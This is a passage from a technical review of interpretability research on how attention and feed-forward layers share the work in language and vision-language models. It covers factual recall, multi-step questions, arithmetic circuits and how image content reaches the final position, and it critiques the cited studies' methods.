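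The year comes before the name in the prompt, so the vector at "2010" contains nothing about Ronaldo, and attention cannot have fetched "Real Madrid" from there. Something at the final position had to combine the year with the player, and the combination depended on feed-forward layers. Those layers may not have done all the combining themselves, because their outputs can also change what later attention heads read from the subject. But when the researchers measured direct contributions in the unaltered runs, feed-forward outputs in a band of upper layers favoured the right club, and those in lower layers barely did.

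Niwa and colleagues then let only the subject, only the final position, or both attend to the year. The separate gains from the two routes added up to the gain from allowing both, to within 5% in three models and 7% in the fourth. Most prompts involved both routes, in proportions that depended on the kind of fact. The subject route supplied 64–75% of the combined gain for questions about who held which office, but only 20–46% for sports teams. These figures are for English prompts that begin with the year, and the subject route would be impossible if the year came after the name.

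### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that hold the fact about his spouse.

They built 82,020 such questions and tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since these don't require both steps. Using Patchscopes, which has the model describe a vector in words, they detected the intermediate person at the end of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, usually in the early layers. The answer appeared later, at the final position. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate person appeared on average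 at layer 8 of 40 and the answer at layer 17.

Biran and colleagues also repeated the top-word test on attention and feed-forward outputs at the final position. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, feed-forward layers came out ahead in every model when the answer was correct:

| Model | Attention output has the answer on top | Feed-forward output has the answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 25.5% | 33.2% |
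| LLaMA 2 13B | 28.8% | 68.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 21.9% | 48.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.5% | 36.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 27.9% | 38.9% |

The timing weakens this evidence for late feed-forward layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, the answer first ranked highest in a feed-forward output at layer 33 on average, about 16 layers after Patchscopes could read it from the residual stream. Patchscopes may detect an answer early because it runs the vector through more layers. Even so, many of these feed-forward outputs could be strengthening an answer that was already there.

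The researchers then looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. A vector that already contains "John Lennon" passes through the earlier layers again, and one of them may hold the fact about his wife. At least one such move produced the right answer for 32–66% of these questions, depending on the model and position.

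This back-patching result shows that the model often had the information it needed, but not in the right order. It overstates how easy the problem is to fix, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs. Their timing data are also mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate person appeared up to three layers later in failed questions than in correct ones, but in the other two, slightly earlier.

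*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) offers another explanation for such failures. A model may learn to produce "John Lennon" as an answer without linking it to "John Lennon" as the start of another fact. Adding training examples that map each name to itself restored two-step reasoning in the paper's experiments. However, the paper describes this link as trivial for well-trained language models, so lateness remains the more likely explanation for the models Biran and colleagues tested.

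### Where the second step happens

Zahedi and colleagues used the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas to test which copy of the intermediate answer, "Texas", the model uses. In Gemma, the J-lens detects "Texas" at the "Dallas" position from layer 6. At the final position, it detects "Texas" at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. From the readouts alone, one would guess that attention delivers "Texas" and late layers turn it into "Austin".

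From the edits, however, Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the copy of the state at the city's token. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento", and similar swaps worked for 92% of pairs of US cities. The same kind of swap at the final position gave the new capital at most 8% of the time. For Dallas, the model named the state, "California", instead.

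That conclusion is reasonable for the US questions, though the failed swap is weaker evidence than the successful one. In the researchers' other tests, J-lens directions were poor at changing the final position's output until near the top of the network, so the swap may have missed the form in which the model uses the state there. They kept only questions the model answered correctly, which left 25 about US cities.

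For cities outside the US, the readouts and edits disagreed in a different way. In 77% of cases, the capital appeared at the final position no later than the country, as if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city's token changed the answer to the new country's capital 98% of the time, so the model could evidently use the country even if it had also memorised a direct link.

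Longer questions fit a strict sequence less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer did at the subject, at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-step questions. They suggest that shallow feed-forward layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that deeper attention layers select among them. An answer readable so early could be little more than a guess from the wording, but it could still tip the model towards the right choice before it has worked through the steps.

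## Do later feed-forward layers compute on what attention delivers?

When a model recalls a fact, feed-forward layers can do much of their computation at the subject's position, before attention moves information about the subject to the final position. Arithmetic allows less of this early computation. A model reading "How much is 25 plus 7?" can't compute the answer at "25", because nothing at that position depends on the 7. It could compute the sum at "7", where attention can reach the "25". But experiments since 2023 have found that most of the computation happens at the end of the prompt, in feed-forward layers after the attention layers that bring in the numbers.

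### Where the sum appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced simple calculations through the 28 blocks of GPT-J. They took two questions with the same wording and operator but different numbers, and patched one layer's output at a time from the first into the second. If r is the first answer and r′ the second, the layer's score is

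    effect = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

where P is a probability before the insertion and P* the probability after it. At the final position, attention had high scores in layers 11 to 18, and feed-forward layers had high scores around layer 20.

A feed-forward output that changes the answer could contain the sum or just pass on the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues tested which by using pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Inserting a layer's output from one question into the other should still disturb the calculation if that output carries the numbers, but should make little difference if it carries only the sum.

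They then added up the effects of all feed-forward layers at all positions, on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the share that came from the second half of the network at the final position:

| Model | Answers differ | Answers are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

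Attention's effects in GPT-J had much the same profile in both conditions, peaking at layer 13. We would expect this if attention delivers the numbers and late feed-forward layers write the result.

Some of the drop may come from the scoring formula. When r and r′ are the same number, the formula reduces to (P* − P)² / (2PP*), which gives small changes a score close to zero. A 10% rise in the answer's probability then scores about 0.005, whereas a 10% rise in P(r) alone adds 0.05 when the answers differ. But the formula is unlikely to explain why the highest-scoring layers also changed. In GPT-J, the strongest late feed-forward effects were in layers 19 and 20 when the answers differed, and in layers 14 to 18 when they were the same.

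GPT-J also does not rely heavily on the late layers every time it produces a number. When the prompt stated how many Paul had of each of two kinds of object and asked for one of those counts, the late layers' share was only 8.7%. For factual questions, their share was 4.2%, and early feed-forward layers at the subject mattered most.

Stolfo and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions with three numbers, after which it got about 40% of them right. The late share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. However, the share for questions with the same answer doubled to 13.6%, so only part of the increase can reflect the result.

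Later work supports the same order of events. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) projected the vector at the final position onto words. The numbers in the question ranked first after attention layers in 45–49% of queries but never appeared among the top words after a feed-forward layer. Usually only one of the two numbers appeared, so the other probably arrives in a form this projection misses.

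*All for One* (2025) suppressed input-specific calculation in the first layers, let information move to the last token in only a few middle layers, and confined the remaining computation to that token. Several models still did mental arithmetic accurately. When the last token attends only to itself, each attention head computes a linear function of that token's normalised vector, so any further nonlinear combination of the numbers has to come almost entirely from feed-forward layers.

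### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied what individual neurons contribute to arithmetic, mainly using prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 blocks. A few attention heads each copied information from one number or the operator to the final position. Probes could read the answer accurately only at that position and only from block 16 on. All the components that mattered there were feed-forward layers. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers when the other neurons were held at their average activations.

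Most of these neurons follow a rule that narrows down the answer without determining it. One neuron in layer 24 activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range. Other rules depend on whether a number is even or which range it falls in. A few such rules can single out one answer. In this example, the first rule is the one from layer 24, the other two are invented, and each adds 1 to the numbers it fits:

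| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure depends on a hand-written list of rules and a cut-off for how well a neuron has to fit, so their knockout tests are better evidence. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on calculations that the rule covered, and by less on others. Accuracy didn't collapse because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, they instead picked the neurons whose rules fitted a particular calculation. Switching off 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

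The rules also help explain Llama's mistakes. When it answered wrongly, the neurons that applied to the calculation together boosted the correct answer slightly less than when it answered correctly. Slightly more neurons applied when it was wrong, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules.

### Numbers as clock hands

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more unified account. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, the vector for a number a is close to a linear function of nine quantities:

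    a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair works like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. The hand for T = 10 gives the last digit, and the hand for T = 2 shows whether the number is even. To add two numbers, the model can add the angles. For 36 + 59, the T = 10 hands are at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. That is the position for 5, the last digit of 95.

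To check that GPT-J uses this format, they rebuilt the first number's vector from the nine quantities and patched it into the model. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete vector. A standard nine-dimensional summary of the vector raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by only 3.09.

They describe three stages in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the clock hands for both numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 use them to build the clock hands for the sum, and feed-forward layers 19 to 27 turn these into the answer. Before layer 19, the inputs to individual neurons depend mainly on the two separate numbers, and from layer 19 on they depend mainly on the sum, which fits this description. Stolfo and colleagues' earlier results for the same model also changed at this depth.

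This is unusually direct evidence that later feed-forward layers build on what attention delivered, because it covers both what they read and what they write. One step is missing, though. Combining two clock hands requires products, as in

    cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward layers use an identity like this, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The account also fits Llama less well, which they think may be due to its gated feed-forward layers.

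The clock account and the partial rules are largely compatible. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a partial rule and is also periodic with T = 2. The disagreement is mostly about whether the neurons together implement one algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for the top neurons preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with those neurons' real activations, so the neurons may also follow rules that the formula doesn't capture.

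Evidence from 2025 suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, combines two pathways when it adds 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. The same feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to calculate the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. These features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the feed-forward layers, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's own neurons.

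The division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers may be less clear than these studies suggest. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, an earlier paper on periodic features, found that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is even. In GPT-J, four of the 20 attention heads that Kantamneni and Tegmark selected carried both the separate numbers and their sum, and may have helped to compute it. Tokenisation also matters, because a model that splits numbers into digits needs extra steps to combine them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for separate feed-forward circuits for each digit position in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, and argues that models solve sums digit by digit.

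### Comparing two years

The same order appears in a task that isn't written as a sum. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next two digits should form a number above 32. Across 10,000 sentences, the model gave later years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than the other years.

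Hanna and colleagues used path patching to send activations from a sentence with the start year 1701 along chosen routes through the model. Several attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the feed-forward layers in the last four blocks (8 to 11) contributed most. When only this circuit received the real start year and everything else received 1701, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When the inputs were reversed, it favoured the wrong years by 36.6 points.

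Vocabulary readouts show that attention heads and feed-forward layers promote different years. The heads attend to the start year, "32", and promote that same number. Feed-forward layers 9 and 10 promote the years after it, and layer 11 promotes roughly the next fifty. Late feed-forward layers build on each other's output as well as on attention's. Corrupting layer 8's direct route to the model's output lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its routes through later feed-forward layers lowered it by 39%. For layer 10, the figures were 56% and 16%.

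Ten of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 together produce a rough version of this comparison. No single neuron can make it, because a neuron can only scale a fixed pattern of years up or down, and the cut-off has to move with the start year.

GPT-2 may only have memorised which years follow which. When the prompt gave an event's end year and the missing word was its start year, the model used the same circuit and still wrongly predicted later years. The feed-forward layers added information that attention didn't deliver, but apparently without a general ability to compare numbers.

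### From a country to its capital

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a case where the new content needs much less computation. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks, one example of a country and its capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens showed that the top word at the final position was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19, with the feed-forward layer in block 19 making the switch.

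This layer's output seems to turn a country into its capital, rather than supply Poland's capital specifically. Merullo and colleagues tested this by saving the output vector and using it in an unrelated prompt, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which GPT-2 would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the output of every feed-forward layer from 18 on with the saved vector, the top word became "Beijing".

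The vector from the Poland prompt can't have contained "Beijing", and the replaced layers could no longer respond to "China", so the vector must have added something that capitals have in common relative to their countries. Similarly, in older word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Chughtai and colleagues later found that feed-forward contributions hardly changed with the subject of a fact, which also suggests that these layers add something shared across subjects.

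The effect was far from complete. Across countries, the right capital's average rank rose from about 10th to 3rd, and it ranked first in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and one for past tenses did so in 7.8%. Subtracting the capitalising vector made words lower-case, as expected if the vector acts by simple addition. In GPT-J, the capitalising vector worked well, but the one for capital cities had only a weak effect. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) offers a possible reason for weak results. It argues that such arithmetic works only in the part of a vector that represents meaning, and that much of the rest concerns things like spelling.

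Merullo and colleagues also compared tasks that require a change with tasks that only require copying. They removed the top 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. When the model had to turn "brown" in the prompt into "Brown", its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, to 1%. When it could copy "brown" unchanged, accuracy fell by 17 points. Attention can largely handle copying without those layers, but capitalizing the word depends on them, even though that change amounts to adding one vector.

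### When separate contributions are enough

Whether a task needs a nonlinear step after attention depends on how its inputs combine. Suppose attention delivers two inputs, a and b, and each contributes separately to the score of every possible answer r:

    score_r = f_r(a) + g_r(b)

Attention heads can produce scores like this without any help from a feed-forward layer at the final position, because their outputs add up. This is enough to copy a number and, as the earlier Paris example showed, it can be enough to name a capital. Surprisingly, it can even be enough for addition. The score

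    score_r = 2ra + 2rb − r² = (a + b)² − (r − a − b)²

is highest when r = a + b, although a and b never interact. But an error of just over half a unit in a + b gives the wrong answer, and the sums in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment went up to 198. They note that models could add in a linear way like this, but their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J's representation of size is too noisy for it to work well. A clock hand for the last digit allows more error, since neighbouring digits are 36° apart, but combining two hands takes a nonlinear step.

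Separate contributions can't work if the task is to say whether a + b is even. Let f(a) + g(b) be the score of "even" minus the score of "odd". It has to be positive if a and b are both even or both odd, and negative otherwise:

    f(0) + g(0) > 0 and f(1) + g(1) > 0
    f(0) + g(1) < 0 and f(1) + g(0) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second, so the four sums can't all have the required sign. Questions about where a footballer played in a given year can have the same structure. If one player moved from Real Madrid to Juventus and another moved the other way, 2010 has to favour a different club for each player. Niwa and colleagues found that the direct effect of the year in such questions almost disappeared when they froze the feed-forward layers at the final position.

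The nonlinear step could also happen elsewhere. An earlier feed-forward layer could combine the inputs at another token, or one input could change which tokens an attention head attends to. Models also use feed-forward layers for tasks that don't strictly need them. In the year task, only one number varies, so a linear map could in principle turn each start year into the right pattern of scores, but GPT-2 used its last four feed-forward layers.

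### A decision that attention seems to write

Deciding whether a goal is short-term or long-term should require little combining of information at the end of the prompt, because the answer depends only on the goal. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, using the 36-block Qwen3-4B and 160 pairs of goals, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family and becoming a top chef in the city. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, patching at the end of the prompt had a peak effect of 0.308 for attention outputs and 0.131 for feed-forward outputs. They concluded that the feed-forward layers reinforce a decision that attention has already written.

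The gap between those numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because attention's 0.308 may include work that later feed-forward layers did in response. The conclusion is still plausible, because much of the work seems to happen before the final position. Feed-forward layers 8 to 11 stood out when the researchers patched all positions at once, but patching the final position alone had no measurable effect before about layer 20. Those earlier layers must therefore have acted at other tokens, perhaps by marking the goal as short-term or long-term before attention moved the result to the final position.

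Late feed-forward layers mattered more when the model had to choose between two investments, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, often with a stated time horizon. The largest effects across 71 pairs of prompts were:

| Component | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention, layer 24 | 0.56 |
| Attention, layer 21 | 0.31 |
| Feed-forward, layer 35 | 0.27 |
| Feed-forward, layer 31 | 0.24 |

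Layer 35 is the last in the network, so its feed-forward output can only affect the answer directly. That output could be strengthening a choice or helping to work it out. The model may not have been working out much, however. In a separate test with horizons of one to five years, where only the six-month option could pay out in time, it picked the other option 47–53% of the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Because the model can't do this task reliably, the task is poorly suited to identifying the layers that would do it.

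Stolfo and colleagues' control could help separate a decision from the information behind it. A researcher would patch between two different goals that are both short-term, or both long-term, and see which layers still have an effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest this test but leave it for future work.

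## How does image content reach a language model's feed-forward layers?

In arithmetic, attention has to bring only a couple of numbers to the end of the prompt, but an image takes up many more tokens. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open vision-language model, turns each image into 576 tokens and places them before the question.

The image tokens come before the question, so they receive no information from it. A feed-forward layer at an image token can help the model recognise a dog, but its output can't depend on whether the question is about the dog's colour or its breed.

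### Two routes to the final position

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) traced how image information moves through four LLaVA models. They used about 920 examples of each of six question types, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and analysed only those that a model answered correctly. They applied attention knockout to nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

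In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, image information reached the question's tokens in two stages. Blocking this transfer around layers 0 to 4 cut the answer's probability by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 cut the probability by about 21% for four types of question and by less for the other two. In the middle layers, information then moved from the question's tokens to the final position, and blocking this step cut the probability by up to about 30%. Stopping the final position from attending directly to the image tokens made almost no difference for most types of question.

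The two stages involved different parts of the picture. Zhang and colleagues separated the image tokens that showed objects named in the question from the rest of the image tokens. The rest accounted for most of the early drop, and the tokens showing named objects accounted for most of the later one. The researchers conclude that the question's tokens first take in the scene as a whole and then the details they need. Part of the early effect may be due to the larger number of other tokens, because the named objects often cover less of the picture than everything else does.

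They also applied the logit lens at the final position. Around the middle of the network, the probability of the right answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. Later layers replaced "up" with "Up". Merullo and colleagues found that adding a single vector can capitalise a word, so a late feed-forward layer that raises the score of "Up" may not be adding anything from the image.

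Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found a more direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first looked for the tokens that hold information about an object. They chose objects that covered about 2–4% of the picture, replaced some of the image tokens with an average token, and counted how often the model stopped recognising the object:

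| Replaced tokens | Average number | Object missing from description | "Is there a…?" answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33 | 72% | 51% |
| Tokens with the largest estimated effect | 40 | 49% | 36% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 3 | 5% | 0% |

The last row tests an idea from research on image encoders, that a few background tokens with very long vectors store a summary of the whole picture. The model hardly needed those tokens here. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated this kind of test on three models and also found that the essential information lay in the tokens within the object's outline. Removing the tokens within the outline harmed the models' ability to locate an object more than their ability to name it.

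Neo and colleagues then stopped the final position from attending to the object's tokens and those next to them, using 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?". When they blocked layers 15 to 24, 82% of the answers were still correct, and when they blocked every layer, 67% were. The final position therefore got some of the information it needed directly from those tokens. For the answers that stayed correct, the information must have travelled through other tokens, or the model could guess the answer from the rest of the scene.

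The two studies may differ partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Four of Zhang and colleagues' six types either offered two options or needed only a yes or no, so the question's tokens could mark the option that fitted the picture. "What is on the bed?" offers no options, and neither does the one type for which Zhang and colleagues saw a slight direct transfer, which asks where in the picture an object is. However, their other open type showed no such transfer.

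A third possibility is that the model gathers information from the whole picture into a few image tokens before the question's tokens draw on it. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the question's tokens drew mainly on the last 36 or so image tokens in LLaVA. To test this possibility, Neo and colleagues blocked attention between the last row of image tokens and the rest of the picture, and the model still answered every question correctly.

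That result rules out a summary that the language model builds in the last row, at least for these questions. The last row could still contain a summary made by the image encoder, where patches can exchange information. The object replacements are better evidence against both kinds of summary. If the last tokens held all the information needed to answer, replacing the object's own tokens should have done little harm.

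### When one token carries the picture

Some models do rely on a single summary token. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, studied Chameleon and Emu3, whose developers trained them from scratch on images and text and which can generate both. In these models, a special token marks the end of the image. The researchers stopped all later text from attending either to this marker or to the image tokens before it, and compared the results with those for LLaVA-OneVision, which builds on an existing language model. Higher scores are better:

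| Model | Text can't attend to | Question answering | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | (no block) | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | (no block) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | (no block) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 |

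In Chameleon, hiding the marker token after the image hurt performance more than hiding all the image tokens before it. Emu3 showed this effect only in captioning, while its question answering suffered more when the image tokens were hidden. LLaVA-OneVision hardly used the marker.

Serra and colleagues also copied the marker's vector from a run on a picture of one animal into a run on a picture of another. The output then favored the first animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. The swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

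In a model with such a gate, the feed-forward layers at the marker can process the whole picture as one vector, and every later token can use the result. In LLaVA, this processing is spread across hundreds of image positions and the question's tokens. But the marker comes before the question, so its vector has to hold enough to answer whatever the user might ask. This may partly explain why question answering declined less than captioning in both models when text could not attend to the marker, since questions about details may depend more on the image tokens.

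Serra and colleagues suggest three causes, including the image encoder and training from scratch. Chameleon's encoder describes how each patch looks, so the model has to assemble the patches into an object before the text can use it. LLaVA-type models use encoders already trained to match pictures with captions. Training from scratch lets a model develop separate representations for images and text. In Chameleon, image and text vectors were nearly at right angles in every layer, with a typical cosine similarity below 0.10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the similarity rose from about 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last.

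The third suggested cause is having to generate images as well as text. This can't be enough by itself, because two other models in the study, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but have no narrow gate. Both started from a text-only language model. The experiments don't separate the other two causes.

The same architecture can work with or without the gate, depending on how developers train it. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with the marker hidden, it learned to send image content through other tokens, and its scores without the marker came close to normal.

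### Where pictures meet stored facts

To answer some questions about an image, such as which city a building is in, the model has to recognise the subject and recall a fact that it probably learned from text. When a prompt names the subject, early and middle feed-forward layers add related facts at the name's tokens. A photograph has no such tokens, so the model must retrieve those facts some other way.

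Basu and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers involved in answering questions such as "Which city is this building located in?". They corrupted the input by replacing "this building" with the name of another landmark, such as the Taj Mahal, so that the model no longer needed the picture. They then restored the original outputs of different layers. In LLaVA-7B, restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect. When they gave the same kind of question in text to the language model LLaVA-7B was built from, the important layers were 4 to 7. They concluded that models retrieve facts in earlier layers when the question is about an image.

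The experiment doesn't establish this, because the picture was the same in both runs. Restoring an early layer at "this building" could simply make the model treat the question as about the picture again, after which later layers could identify the building and retrieve its city. The researchers changed the words instead of the picture because, when they added noise to hundreds of image tokens, restoring individual layers no longer clearly brought back the answer.

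Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, avoided both problems by swapping the picture for one of another person. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on profiles of fictional people, then asked "Where does this person live?" about a photograph. They also asked the same question about a named person, swapping the name instead of the picture. After each swap, they restored one layer's attention or feed-forward output for a whole group of tokens and measured how much of the answer's log-probability returned.

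Feed-forward outputs had their largest effect at the name's tokens in layers 0 to 5 for names, and at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 for faces. In both cases, attention mattered most at the final position in the middle and late layers. Two Qwen models showed the same general pattern. Recall from a face therefore resembles recall from text, but requires several more layers of processing first.

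Restoring a layer could also bring back only the person's identity, which other layers would then use to find the city. To test where the model stores what it has learned, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the fine-tuned LLaVA into the version that had not been trained on the profiles. Copying only the feed-forward weights produced 79% of the improvement from copying both the feed-forward and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights produced 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap. The largest gains came from feed-forward layers 8 to 15, close to the layers that mattered for faces.

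They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to forget some of the people, changing only a few layers at a time:

| Layers changed | True facts about forgotten people | True facts about other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 83% |
| Feed-forward, largest effect | 50% | 77% |
| Attention, largest effect | 74% | 77% |
| Feed-forward, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that contained a true fact. Changing random feed-forward layers destroyed the model's ability to answer, so the low figure in that row for people the model was meant to forget doesn't reflect selective forgetting. Changing the layers from the tracing experiment removed much more of the targeted information than changing attention did, and harmed other answers to the same extent.

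This is good evidence that feed-forward layers held much of what the models learned about these people. It doesn't show whether the layers link a face to a person, a person to a city, or both. It may also tell us more about where new facts are stored during fine-tuning than about where a model stores facts from its original training. The models learned about the fictional people from matching pictures and text, while a language model has usually been trained on text about real landmarks and people long before it receives any images.

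### Skipping the early layers

If names mainly need the first few feed-forward layers and faces need later ones, image tokens might be able to skip the early layers. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) tested this in several open models by copying the image tokens' vectors unchanged from one layer to a later one and stopping text from attending to the image in between. Average scores stayed above 0.9 when image tokens skipped the first six layers, on a scale where 1 is normal performance and 0 is performance without the image. When text tokens skipped just a few early layers, performance on language tasks fell almost to chance.

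Skipping five layers in a row did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. A lower probability doesn't always change an answer, so Zhang and colleagues' early 60% drop may not conflict with this. If the right answer's probability fell by 60%, from 0.90 to 0.36, it could still be the most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues also found less early transfer from the background in the 7B model than in the 13B one.

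In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, stopping text from attending to the image between about layers 6 and 12 did little harm by itself, but also skipping the image tokens' own processing in those layers caused a large drop in performance. The feed-forward layers at the image tokens' positions and attention among those tokens must therefore have been computing something the model needed before it passed the result to the text.

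Palacios and colleagues also measured when pictures and words take on a similar form. They ran each question once with an image and once with a caption in its place, and compared the final position's vectors. For each image prompt i, they found the most similar image prompt, then looked up how close its captioned version was to the captioned version of i. If r_i is its place in that ranking and N is the number of prompts, the score is

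    Δ = (2 / N²) Σ_i r_i

Δ is close to 0 if prompts have the same neighbours in both versions, and about 1 if the two sets of vectors are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2. After the models learned to use images, the two versions matched best in the middle of the network, at around layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layers 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B.

To test whether these layers matter in training, the researchers repeated the last stage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's training but updated only layers 6 to 16 of the language model. This model reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's average performance. Updating all the other layers instead, nearly twice as many, gave 93.7%. The researchers updated attention and feed-forward weights together, so the comparison identifies a range of layers but doesn't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward layers. Most of the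 tasks were also about things visible in the picture, and recalling facts about those things might still depend on the early layers.

### Recognising the subject too late

Arriving in the middle layers can cause trouble if the facts are in earlier ones. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 vision-language models with their text-only counterparts, or with the same model given text where there was no separate version. They used factual questions about people, places and things, and excluded any picture whose subject the model couldn't name. Even so, 11 of the 14 models answered fewer questions correctly from a picture than from a name. Some of the results were:

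| Model | Name in text | Picture | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |

Venhoff and colleagues then estimated the effect of restoring each layer in five of the models. When the prompt gave a name, the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle and late layers at the final position mattered. When it gave a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same two sites. The three LLaVA models used only the middle and late layers at the final position, so the early feed-forward layers that normally recall facts contributed little.

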